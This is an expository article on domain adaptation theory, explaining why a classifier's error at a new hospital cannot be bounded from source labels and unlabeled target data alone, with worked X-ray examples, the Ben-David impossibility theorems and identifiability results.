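# When a classifier's error cannot be bounded after a change of data: the impossibility theorems and the assumptions that get round them

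## The problem: a classifier tested in one setting and used in another

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that do not. Developers train it on examples whose correct category, or label, they know, and then test it on other labeled examples to measure how often it errs on data of that kind. Other people may then use it on somewhat different data. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning theory that studies this situation, in which the labels come from one distribution of data and the classifier has to work on another.

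A typical case is a medical image classifier that passes its test at one hospital and is then used at another. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) lists what may differ between the two hospitals, including scanners, scanning protocols, disease prevalence, patient demographics and radiologists' reporting conventions.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai, 0.717 on images from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 0.756 on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The Indiana score was not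 statistically distinguishable from the Mount Sinai score, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Newer networks show the same pattern. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on a Stanford collection and tested them on images from another hospital system. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.810 for one network and from 0.914 to 0.836 for the other, so the two networks changed rank. The evidence for that change is weak, because the Stanford test had only 202 images and the networks' confidence intervals overlap at both sites. Some drops are much smaller. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports a chest CT model that fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

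AUC can also hide a failure. In practice, a hospital acts on cases where the model's score exceeds a set threshold. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested a breast-screening model on images from other manufacturers' scanners in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. AUC held up, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms at the preset threshold shifted substantially. A simulated software update that sharpened the images had a similar effect. The error that matters for safety is therefore that of the whole classifier, including its threshold.

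### What an ordinary test establishes

Suppose developers freeze a classifier, draw 3,000 independent cases at random from the home hospital's patients, and find that it labels all of them correctly. If its true error rate on those patients were ε, the probability of this result would be (1 − ε)^3000, which is at most e^(−3000ε). This upper limit falls to 5% when ε = ln(20)/3000, or about 0.001. So, with 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 0.1%.

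*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the general rule that a classifier with no errors on m fresh cases has an error rate of at most ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. Another inequality in the tutorial covers tests with some errors. For 30 errors in 3,000 cases, it bounds the error rate at about 1.7%.

The rule holds for any classifier, however complicated, and any distribution of patients. But it requires that the developers fix the classifier before they see the test cases, and that the cases come independently from that distribution. Langford describes this independent sampling as the only unverifiable assumption in the model.

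The assumption that test cases and later cases are drawn from the same population fails at the new hospital, because all 3,000 test cases came from somewhere else. One kind of image could make up one case in 10,000 at the original hospital and half of all cases at the new one. A classifier that gets every image of this kind wrong and all others right would have a 74% chance of making no errors on the 3,000 test cases, but it would be wrong half the time at the new hospital.

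### Source, target and the ways they differ

The labeled training and test data come from the *source distribution* S, which here is the distribution of the home hospital's images and their correct labels. The *target distribution* T is the distribution of inputs and true labels in deployment, which here is at the new hospital. For a classifier h, the *source error* Err_S(h) is the probability that h mislabels an example drawn from S, and the *target error* Err_T(h) is the same probability for T. The 3,000-case test bounds Err_S(h), but the error that affects patients at the new hospital is Err_T(h).

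A *hypothesis class* H is the set of classifiers that a learner may choose from, or that its choice is compared with. Suppose software gives each X-ray a number for how cloudy the lungs look. One simple hypothesis class contains, for each cutoff t, the rule "report pneumonia if the number exceeds t". The *VC dimension* of a class measures its richness and is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. The cutoff rules have VC dimension 1 because they can give any single image either label, but no cutoff reports pneumonia in the clearer of two images and not in the cloudier one. A learner generally needs more data to choose well from a richer class.

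T can differ from S in several ways. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency, but each input keeps the same label probabilities. For example, the new hospital may see older patients, but any given image is as likely to indicate pneumonia there as at the original hospital. Under *label shift*, the classes change in frequency, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Pneumonia may be rarer at the new hospital, for example, but look the same when it occurs. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call the medical versions population shift and prevalence shift.

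These two assumptions usually exclude each other. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 50% of images with pneumonia and 5% of images without it. If 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, an image with the shadow has an 84% chance of showing pneumonia. If 1.2% of patients have it, the chance is 11%. Covariate shift fails because the same image has a different probability of showing pneumonia in the two settings, even though the disease looks the same in both.

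Zech and colleagues recorded these two prevalences at Mount Sinai and NIH, but their data are not a clean example of label shift because the labeling rules also differed. The software that labeled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one at NIH. Castro and colleagues call a change in the labeling rule "annotation shift" and a change of scanner or protocol "acquisition shift." A move between hospitals can involve label shift and both of these at once.

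The *density ratio* w(x) is how many times more likely an input x is under T than under S. If X-rays from portable bedside machines make up 10% of images at the original hospital and 40% at the new one, and these X-rays otherwise look alike at both hospitals, then w(x) = 4 for each of them. For the rare images in the misleading-test example, w(x) = 5,000.

Here, S and T have *overlapping support* when every set of inputs with positive probability under T also has positive probability under S. Overlap fails if the new hospital has a scanner whose images look unlike any the home hospital produces. The *uncovered mass* u is the share of target inputs outside the region that the source data covered.

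A finite sample cannot determine whether two supports overlap, but it can show how nearly separate two distributions are. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and wrong for 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. If Mount Sinai is the source and NIH the target, the density ratio must average roughly 4,000 or more over the images that this network assigns to NIH. The average stays above 1,000 even at the unfavorable end of the confidence intervals, so a ratio of 5,000 is plausible for whole images.

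A difference between hospitals' images may still be harmless. One clue to the hospital was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, which has no bearing on pneumonia. But the network could identify the hospital without the marker, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. In pathology, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that a simple logistic classifier readily told images from new sites apart from those of the home site, and that the AUC of the tumor model under study dropped on the new sites.

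### Learning a classifier and bounding its error

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) defines the standard setting. A method receives m labeled examples, drawn independently from S, and n unlabeled inputs, drawn independently from T. It receives no target labels, so it is a *label-free method*. This setting is realistic for a hospital installing new software, which has plenty of its own images but finds correct labels slow and expensive to get. In breast screening, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, the confirmed diagnosis is not yet available when the software reads the image.

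A label-free method may have either of two tasks, and different theorems apply to each.

In *learning*, the method chooses a classifier. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's target error is at most ε above Err_T(H), the lowest target error that the class H allows. Ben-David and colleagues state their results for this task.

In *bounding*, the classifier h is already fixed, and the method must produce a number b such that Err_T(h) ≤ b with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting b = 1 always satisfies this condition but gives no information about h, so a useful method must also keep b close to the true error, say within ε.

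Finding a good classifier is a separate task from bounding a classifier's error, and it is possible to succeed at one and fail at the other. If the best cutoff rule for the new hospital errs on 30% of its images, a learner that finds a rule with 31% error has succeeded at the first task, even if nobody at the hospital knows the rule's error rate. A valid upper bound of 41% on a classifier's error is a success at the second task, even if the classifier is poor.

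A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The classifier normally exists before anyone writes its safety case, and the hospital that buys it may be unable to retrain it. The safety case therefore mostly needs a bound on the error of that one fixed system, and its central claim is something like "it mislabels fewer than 1 in 100 images". Evidence that the classifier is close to the best in its class doesn't support such a claim unless we also know how good the best is. Learning guarantees become relevant when the safety case covers a procedure that adapts the classifier to each new site.

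Bounding the error is also different from estimating it. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, start from the same materials: a trained model, labeled source data for validation, and unlabeled target images. In the simplest version of their method, they rescale the model's confidence scores, class by class, until the scores match its accuracy on the source data. They then average the rescaled scores over the target images to estimate target accuracy. On real-world classification tasks, this cut the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. That result is useful, but it covers only the shifts they tested, and the method gives no upper bound on the error at the next hospital.

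### What a finite-sample guarantee requires

The theorems concern *finite-sample guarantees*. Such a guarantee gives two sample sizes, m(ε, δ) and n(ε, δ), for an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ chosen in advance. With samples of those sizes, the method must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair (S, T) that the assumptions allow.

A finite-sample guarantee fixes the sample sizes before anyone looks at the data. A weaker result would guarantee only that, for each pair (S, T), the method succeeds once the samples are large enough for that pair. This is little help to a hospital, which does not know which pair it faces and so cannot tell whether it needs 10,000 images or ten billion. Langford's rule for ordinary tests is a finite-sample guarantee. About 3,000 error-free cases establish an error below 0.1% at 95% confidence for any distribution of patients, provided that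 the test and deployment patients come from the same one.

When S and T differ, whether a guarantee is possible depends on which pairs the assumptions allow. With no assumptions, the allowed pairs include one in which every image at the new hospital has the opposite label from the one we would expect from the home data. Castro and colleagues note that performance after deployment can be arbitrarily poor without assumptions. Each added assumption removes some pairs, and a guarantee becomes possible when the remaining pairs are similar enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift, the most popular assumption, does not remove enough of them.

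### The assumptions in dispute

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) divides the candidate assumptions into those about how the inputs of S and T are related and those about how their labels are related. The dispute is mainly about three of these assumptions.

A *bounded density ratio* means w(x) never exceeds some known number. The *ratio bound* B is the largest value of w(x) in the region the source data covers. If B = 4, no kind of image in that region is more than four times as common at the new hospital as at the original one.

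*Overlapping support* is the weaker requirement that the home hospital could have produced every kind of image the new hospital produces, so that u = 0. A finite bound on the density ratio over all target inputs implies overlap, but the ratio can still be arbitrarily large under overlap alone.

The assumption of a *shared good classifier* is that one classifier in H does well on both distributions, though nobody needs to know which one. It concerns labels as well as inputs. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) builds its analysis on this assumption and measures it by the *joint error* λ, the smallest value of Err_S(h) + Err_T(h) for any single h in H. If some cutoff on the cloudiness score errs on 2% of images at the home hospital and 3% at the new one, λ is at most 5%.

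## The 2010 theorems: what cannot be learned without target labels

The assumption of a shared good classifier leads to an upper bound on a classifier's target error, which is the sum of its source error, a measure of how much the inputs of S and T differ, and λ. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave the first version of this bound, and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David and colleagues) gave the form in general use. The impossibility theorems then showed that covariate shift cannot replace either small λ or similar inputs, whatever learner is used.

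### The upper bound

The measure of input difference considers only the places where classifiers in H disagree. Two cutoff rules with cutoffs 0.3 and 0.5 disagree on exactly the images whose cloudiness score lies between those numbers. If 10% of the home hospital's images fall in that range and 16% of the new hospital's do, the gap for this pair of rules is 6 percentage points. The *HΔH-divergence* is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of classifiers h and h′ in H:

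d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

The factor of two is a convention, and the bound cancels it. For every h in H,

Err_T(h) ≤ Err_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

To prove this, let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, so that λ = Err_S(h*) + Err_T(h*). The proof compares h with h* on the target, moves the comparison to the source, and then compares h with the true labels there.

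1. Whenever h mislabels a target input, either h* mislabels it too or h and h* disagree. So Err_T(h) ≤ Err_T(h*) + Pr_T[h ≠ h*].
2. By the definition of the divergence, Pr_T[h ≠ h*] ≤ Pr_S[h ≠ h*] + ½·d_HΔH(S, T).
3. Whenever h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong. So Pr_S[h ≠ h*] ≤ Err_S(h) + Err_S(h*).

Together, these steps show that the target error of h is at most Err_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T) + λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*. Steps 1 and 3 both use the triangle inequality, with the rate of disagreement as the distance. If a cutoff rule errs on 2% of source images, the largest gap is 6 points and λ is 5%, the rule's target error is at most 13%.

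Taking the largest gap over all sets of inputs, not only those on which two classifiers in H can disagree, also gives a valid bound. But for arbitrary distributions this gap cannot be estimated accurately from any finite sample, and it includes differences between S and T that don't affect the error of any classifier in H.

### Which terms are measurable without target labels

An ordinary test on labeled source data estimates Err_S(h). Unlabeled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate the divergence, because its definition uses the classifiers' outputs but no true labels. In practice, the calculation is a classification problem. One marks every source input 0 and every target input 1, and searches for the region of disagreement that best separates the two groups. The divergence is larger when that region separates them better.

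To allow for sampling error in the estimate, Ben-David and colleagues add 4√((2d·ln(2k) + ln(2/δ))/k) to the bound, where k is the number of unlabeled inputs from each distribution and d is the VC dimension of H. For cutoff rules and 3,000 images from each hospital, this allowance is 0.34 at 95% confidence. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, which have VC dimension 1,601, the allowance is still 0.86 with a million images from each. It shrinks to zero as k grows, whatever S and T are, but at realistic sample sizes it can easily be large enough to make the bound uninformative.

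The divergence is also hard to compute. For linear classifiers, finding the best separating region is intractable in general, so researchers train an approximate separator. An imperfect separator underestimates the divergence, but a valid upper bound on error needs an estimate at least as large as the true value. Ben-David and colleagues used such an approximation on Amazon reviews of five kinds of products, with clothing reviews as the target. Source domains with larger estimated divergence gave higher target error. But Ben-David and colleagues did not present the numbers as guarantees, and for book and DVD reviews the estimated divergence alone was well above ½.

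The divergence between real data sets can be close to its maximum of 2. Zech and colleagues' network almost always identified the hospital an image came from. If H contains networks like that one and the rule that labels every image 0, the largest gap is at least about 0.999, and the bound then allows almost any target error.

A classifier's error can be small even when the divergence is large enough to make the bound useless. In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues took a program trained to tag words by part of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the raw features, the estimated divergence was 1.796 out of a maximum of 2, yet the program tagged about three quarters of the biomedical words correctly.

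The remaining term, λ, includes the target error of h*, so it depends on target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labeled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For the Amazon reviews, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. This was a judgment about language that the unlabeled reviews could not have confirmed.

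In ordinary learning, a class that fits the true labels badly has high training error on a large sample, so the problem can be detected. The 2006 paper notes that in domain adaptation, H may contain a classifier that is perfect on S but none that does well on both S and T, and this cannot be detected from the source labels.

Other bounds have the same difficulty. Redko, Morvant and colleagues found a "nonestimable" term in most of the bounds they reviewed in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020). In *Domain Adaptation* (2009), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved a variant that can be much tighter than the bound with λ. If H contains a single classifier that errs on 10% of inputs under both S and T, the bound with λ allows a target error of 30%, while the variant gives exactly 10%. But the variant includes the lowest target error in H, and estimating that also requires target labels.

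### The two theorems

If the divergence and λ are both small, a learner can ignore the target inputs and pick the classifier with the fewest errors on the source sample. The upper bound guarantees that this classifier has a low target error. The harder question is whether a learner that also uses the unlabeled target inputs can cope with a large divergence or a large λ, especially under covariate shift.

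The impossibility paper by Ben-David and colleagues rules this out with two theorems. In both, T_X is a distribution of unlabeled target inputs, f is a function that labels every input 0 or 1, and T_f is the target distribution that results when f labels the inputs from T_X.

Theorem 1 is about small λ. It applies to any class H for which, within some set of inputs, the regions that its classifiers label 1 are nested inside one another and number more than two. Cutoff rules meet this condition. For every ε > 0, there exist S and T_X such that, for every label-free learner and all sample sizes m and n, there exists a labeling f with these properties:

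- the joint error λ of S and T_f is at most ε;
- S and T_f satisfy covariate shift;
- with probability at least 1/2 over the samples, the learner's classifier has a target error of at least 1/2.

Theorem 2 is about small divergence. It applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which includes every class of finite VC dimension when the inputs are infinite in number. For every ε > 0, there exist S and T_X such that, for every label-free learner and all sample sizes m and n, there exists a labeling f with these properties:

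- the HΔH-divergence between the inputs of S and T_X is at most ε;
- S and T_f satisfy covariate shift;
- with probability at least 1/2 over the samples, the learner's classifier has a target error of at least 1/2.

These results are strong because S and T_X are chosen before the learner, so every learner fails for the same pair. Only the labels of the target inputs depend on the learner and the sample sizes. Even a developer who knew S and T_X exactly and designed a learner for them would get no guarantee.

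The theorems imply that for each learner there is a labeling, consistent with all the assumptions, on which it does badly at least half the time. They do not imply that a given learner usually fails, and the same learner may do perfectly on another labeling. The authors take it for granted that domain adaptation often works in practice.

### Odd and even points

The proof of Theorem 2 is short when H is the class of cutoff rules on the numbers from 0 to 1. The rule h_t labels an input 1 if it is below t and 0 otherwise.

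The construction starts from Example 6 in the impossibility paper. It uses 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, numbered in order. The source distribution is uniform over the 100 odd-numbered points, which are all labelled 0, and the target distribution is uniform over the 100 even-numbered points, which are all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions, so no point can have different label probabilities in the two.

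The divergence is only 0.02. Two cutoff rules disagree on the points between their cutoffs. Odd and even points alternate, so any such stretch contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. The largest gap is therefore 1/100, and the divergence is twice that gap.

In contrast, λ is almost as large as it could be. The rule with cutoff 0 labels everything 0, which is right for every source point and wrong for every target point. Raising the cutoff past the lowest even point corrects one target error. To correct another, the cutoff must also pass an odd point, which adds a source error of the same size. The smallest possible sum is 0.99. With N points of each kind, the divergence is 2/N and λ is 1 − 1/N. (The paper gives slightly different values, which are approximations and leave out the factor of two.)

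In this example, the upper bound is exact. For the rule with cutoff 0, the bound is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and the rule mislabels every target point.

To turn the example into a theorem about all learners, we keep the two sets of inputs and consider two possible labelings, g and g′. Both label the odd points 0, as in the source data. On the even points, g gives 1 and g′ gives 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases. The learner receives odd points labeled 0 and unlabeled even points, and these samples have the same distribution whether the true labeling is g or g′.

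Now take any classifier that the learner might produce. Suppose it labels 30 of the even points 1 and the other 70 points 0. Its target error is 70% if g is the truth and 30% if g′ is. Every even point that it gets right under one labeling, it gets wrong under the other, so the two errors always sum to 1:

Err_{T_g}(h) + Err_{T_g′}(h) = 1.

For every possible pair of samples, then, at least one of the two errors is 1/2 or more. So the probability of an error of at least 1/2 under g and the same probability under g′ add up to at least 1. One of these probabilities must therefore be at least 1/2, and its labeling is the f in the theorem. If the learner makes random choices, the probabilities include them and the argument is unchanged.

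The theorem's lower bound on the error cannot be raised above 1/2, because a learner that labels half of the even points 1 and the other half 0 has an error of exactly 1/2 under both labelings. In the worst case, then, a learner with unlimited data does no better than this one, which ignores its data.

The same pair of labelings proves that no method can estimate λ without target labels. λ is 0.99 under g but 0 under g′, where the rule with cutoff 0 makes no errors anywhere. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least 0.495 in one of the two cases.

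For richer classes, two random sets of points can replace the odd and even ones. If H has a finite VC dimension and the sets are large enough, every region of disagreement contains nearly the same share of each set. The rest of the proof is identical.

The example shows a general limit of the covariate shift assumption, which restricts the labels only of inputs that occur under both distributions. Two X-rays are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so the labelled images from one hospital do not directly determine the label of any image from another. The impossibility paper makes the same point about any task where the possible inputs greatly outnumber the sampled ones, since every pattern of labels in the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. Zech and colleagues' hospital-identifying network suggests that the same may be true of whole distributions. If an image always reveals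 its hospital, covariate shift holds however the two hospitals' labels differ.

More data does not help in this example. The learner must fail on at least one of the two labelings at infinitely many sample sizes. So it also fails to meet the weaker standard, which lets the sample size needed for success depend on the pair (S, T).

### When reweighting works and when it fails

Theorem 1 needs a different construction, because small λ means that one cutoff rule does well on both distributions. The construction combines two further examples designed to test *reweighting*, a popular method that weights the labeled source examples so that their inputs resemble the target inputs, and then trains on the weighted examples. Mansour and colleagues proposed choosing the weights that minimize the largest gap in disagreement between the weighted source sample and the target sample.

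In Example 7, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the target inputs are spread evenly from 1 − r to 1, where r can be any number between 0 and 1/4. In both distributions, inputs between 1 − 3r and 1 − r have label 0, and all others have label 1. With r = 0.1, the labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 from 0.9 to 1, where all the target inputs lie.

No cutoff rule can reproduce this pattern. The best one for the source has its cutoff at 0.7 and errs only on the top strip, which contains 10% of source inputs but every target input. A cutoff of 1 labels everything 1, which is wrong for 20% of source inputs and for no target inputs. A learner that only minimizes its source error will choose a cutoff near 0.7 and so mislabel every target input.

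Reweighting puts nearly all the weight on source examples in the top strip, where the labels are all 1, so the learner chooses a cutoff near 1. The learner's target error goes to zero as the samples grow.

Example 8 has the same source distribution and the same target inputs, but every target input now has label 0. A cutoff of 0.7 classifies all of them correctly. Reweighting still puts the weight on the top strip of the source, where the labels are 1, and chooses a cutoff near 1, so its target error goes to 1.

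| With r = 0.1 | Example 7 | Example 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True label of every target input | 1 | 0 |
| Joint error λ (general formula) | 0.2 (2r) | 0.1 (r) |
| Half the HΔH-divergence (general formula) | 0.9 (1 − r) | 0.9 (1 − r) |
| Lowest target error of any cutoff rule | 0 | 0 |
| Target error of the best rule for the source | 1 | 0 |
| Target error after reweighting, with large samples | 0 | 1 |

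The two examples differ only in their target labels, so a learner without those labels receives the same data in both. The quantities in the upper bound are also nearly the same. Reweighting is the right choice in one example but fails badly in the other, and the data can't be used to determine which case applies.

The upper bound helps to explain why reweighting fails in Example 8. Half the divergence falls from 0.9 to about 0, but the joint error λ rises from 0.1 to 1. The reweighted source has the same inputs as the target but opposite labels, so every classifier's errors on the two sum to 1. In Example 7, the labels in the strip agree, and reweighting reduces both the divergence and λ to about 0.

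Example 8 has a weakness as a case against reweighting, because it violates the covariate shift assumption. An input of 0.95 has label 1 under S and label 0 under T. Supporters of reweighting usually assume covariate shift, so they could fairly reply that the method was not meant for such cases.

The proof of Theorem 1 fixes this by putting the source and target inputs in the top strip on different points of a fine grid. The source inputs there occupy only the odd-numbered points, where they have label 1, and the target inputs occupy only the even-numbered points. Below the strip, the source is unchanged. The target again has two possible labelings. Labeling g assigns 1 to the even points, as in Example 7, and labeling g′ assigns them 0, as in Example 8. No input occurs under both S and T, so covariate shift holds for both labelings.

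The joint error λ is small in both cases. If g is the true labelling, a cutoff of 1 has a source error of 2r and no target error. If g′ is the true labelling, a cutoff of 1 − 3r has a source error of r and no target error. So λ is at most 2r, and setting r to ε/2 or less (and below 1/4) meets the theorem's condition. The divergence stays large because the strip contains all of the target inputs but only a fraction r of the source inputs.

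The rest of the argument is the same as before. The learner's data have the same distribution under g and g′, and its errors under the two labelings sum to 1, so under one of them its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Each labeling has a good shared classifier, but the two classifiers differ, and the learner cannot tell which one it needs. The theorem also applies to broader classes, such as linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin.

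### What if the source covers every target input?

Both proofs use target inputs that the source never produces. Many researchers who assume covariate shift also assume overlapping support, which excludes such inputs, so these proofs alone do not show that the theorems hold under both assumptions.

Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving the missing points a very small probability under the source doesn't change the outcome. Suppose the source produces an even-numbered point once in a million examples, with the label that f gives it. The supports now overlap and covariate shift still holds. The divergence and λ change by about a millionth. A sample of 10,000 source examples contains at least one of these points with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, which is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the learner's data are the same under g and g′, and the earlier argument applies. So under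 one of the labelings, the learner still has an error of at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 49.5%.

This reply is correct, but it changes the order of the quantifiers. In the original theorems, a single S defeats the learner at every sample size. When the supports overlap, the tiny probability has to be chosen after the sample size is fixed. Ten million source examples would contain about ten of the even-numbered points, and the learner could tell from their labels whether g or g′ was true. To defeat a learner with that much data, the probability must be smaller.

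Overlap alone still gives no finite-sample guarantee, because whatever sample size is fixed in advance, there are pairs that satisfy overlap but in which the relevant inputs are too rare for that sample to be enough. With overlap, the learner in this example can meet only the weaker standard, which requires it to succeed once it has enough data for the particular pair.

The X-ray data suggest that this kind of scarcity is realistic. In a sample of 10,000 Mount Sinai images, the hospital-identifying network would misclassify only two or three as NIH images. That rate is far higher than one in a million, but two or three images are too few to estimate an error rate.

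### What the theorems leave open

The authors conclude from the two theorems and the upper bound that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". It cannot replace small divergence or small λ, and it adds nothing when both hold. They also describe both conditions as necessary.

Small divergence and small λ are "necessary" only in a limited sense. The theorems show that covariate shift plus just one of them is not enough, but they do not rule out replacing the missing one with a different assumption. In Example 7, the divergence is 1.8, close to the maximum, yet reweighting succeeds because covariate shift holds and the density ratio is only 10 in the strip where the target inputs lie, so one source example in ten comes from that strip.

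A bounded density ratio is such an assumption, and neither theorem covers it. In his 2012 talk, Ben-David lists it as a separate way to compare distributions, which uses the ratio of two probabilities, while the HΔH-divergence uses their difference. In Example 6, the probability of any region of disagreement differs by at most one percentage point between S and T, yet the density ratio on the even points is infinite, or a million after the tiny-probability repair. A ratio bound of B = 4 would require the source to produce even points at least a quarter of the time. A sample of 10,000 would then include about 2,500 labelled even points, and the learner could easily tell g from g′.

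## Limits on measuring a fixed classifier's error and on sample size

The 2010 theorems are about learning, but their construction with odd and even points also rules out a useful bound on the error of a fixed classifier. The rule that labels every input 0 mislabels every target input if g is the true labeling and none if g′ is. If a label-free method's bound is valid under g, it must equal 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. The method receives the same data under g′, so its bound equals 1 with the same probability there, although the actual error is 0.

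In that example, the source never produces the inputs that matter for target error. Target error can remain undetermined even when the source produces each of them often.

### Three answers from the same data

Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia exactly when an X-ray shows a certain shadow. Let x = 1 if the shadow is there and 0 if it isn't, and let y = 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. At the home hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia, and the shadow appears in 90% of images with pneumonia and 20% of images without it. The classifier therefore misses 10% of the pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 20% of the other patients, so its source error is 15%.

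At the new hospital, 27% of images show the shadow, compared with 55% at the home hospital. The density ratio is therefore 0.27/0.55 ≈ 0.49 for images with the shadow and 0.73/0.45 ≈ 1.62 for the others. The supports overlap, and the ratio bound B is only 1.62. Suppose also that the developers know all these percentages exactly, as they would with unlimited labeled source data and unlimited unlabeled target images.

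Under covariate shift, the home hospital's label probabilities also hold for the target data, so 9 in 11 images with the shadow show pneumonia, as does 1 in 9 of those without it. The target error is then 0.27 × 2/11 + 0.73 × 1/9, or about 13%.

Under label shift, the shadow still appears in 90% of pneumonia cases and 20% of other cases, and only the share π of patients with pneumonia changes. The equation 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27 gives π = 0.1. The target error is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, which is 19%.

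With no assumption, the error can be anything. It is 0% if the new hospital's images show pneumonia exactly when they have the shadow, and 100% if they show pneumonia exactly when they lack it.

| Assumption | Pneumonia rate with the shadow | Pneumonia rate without it | Target error of the classifier | Target error of always reporting "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 82% | 11% | 13% | 30% |
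| Label shift | 33% | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

All three rows fit the same data. The data don't even show whether the classifier is better than a rule that never reports pneumonia, because the classifier is better under covariate shift and worse under label shift.

Unlabeled images can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the share of images with the shadow must lie between 20% and 90%, so a share of 10% would have ruled out label shift. Covariate shift is harder to refute because, when the supports overlap, it is compatible with any mix of inputs. A share of 27% is consistent with both assumptions.

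### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this problem is general. They call a classifier's target accuracy *identifiable* if the assumptions and the known distributions leave only one value for it. Their Proposition 1 supposes that we know S completely and know the distribution of the target inputs. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if the assumptions and this knowledge leave only one possibility for the label probabilities of the target inputs.

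The proof for two classes uses q(x), the probability that a target input x has label 1. If only one function q is possible, it determines the error of any classifier, which is the classifier's probability of being wrong, averaged over target inputs.

For the other direction, suppose two functions q and q′ are both possible and differ on a set of inputs with positive target probability. Let h be a classifier that outputs 0 where q(x) > q′(x) and 1 where q(x) < q′(x).

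- Where h outputs 0, it errs with probability q(x) in one case and q′(x) in the other, and q(x) is larger.
- Where h outputs 1, it errs with probability 1 − q(x) or 1 − q′(x), and 1 − q(x) is larger.

So h has a higher target error under q than under q′. The gap is the average of |q(x) − q′(x)| over the target inputs. Both functions fit everything we know, so the error of h is not identifiable.

In the X-ray example, the pneumonia rate for both kinds of image is higher under covariate shift than under label shift. The h in the proof is therefore the rule that always reports "no pneumonia", and its error is 30% under covariate shift and 10% under label shift. Any single estimate of this error is wrong by at least 10 percentage points under one of the two assumptions.

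The proposition covers all classifiers at once, and its proof chooses one whose error cannot be identified. A particular classifier's error may be identifiable even when q is not. For example, if we know that 10% of the new hospital's patients have pneumonia, we know that a classifier that never reports pneumonia is wrong for 10% of patients, even if we don't know which ones. But with no assumptions at all, no two-class classifier's error is identifiable, because the true labels could agree with its predictions everywhere or nowhere.

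Garg and colleagues summarize the result as showing that identifying a classifier's accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier, but it can be harder. Suppose we know only that every target input has label 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The best classifier then labels everything 1, but its error could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

Covariate shift with overlapping support is enough to identify q, because each target input has the same label probabilities as in the source. Label shift is enough if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent, so that no mixture of inputs can arise from two different sets of class frequencies. For example, if the shadow were equally common with and without pneumonia, the equation for π would have no unique solution.

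Corollary 1 shows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. This includes the predictor that Garg and colleagues propose. Two possible functions q can give the same classifier different errors, but the method receives the same information in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

Their own illustration is a continuous version of the X-ray example. The inputs of each class follow a bell curve, and the two curves are mixed in different proportions in S and T. They state that the error under covariate shift then differs from the error under label shift for every classifier, but at least one classifier has the same error under both. The rules "always 0" and "always 1" have errors that sum to 1 under either assumption, so if covariate shift gives the higher error for one rule, label shift gives the higher error for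 the other. As a cutoff moves gradually from one rule to the other, the errors under the two assumptions must be equal at some point. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which they differ.

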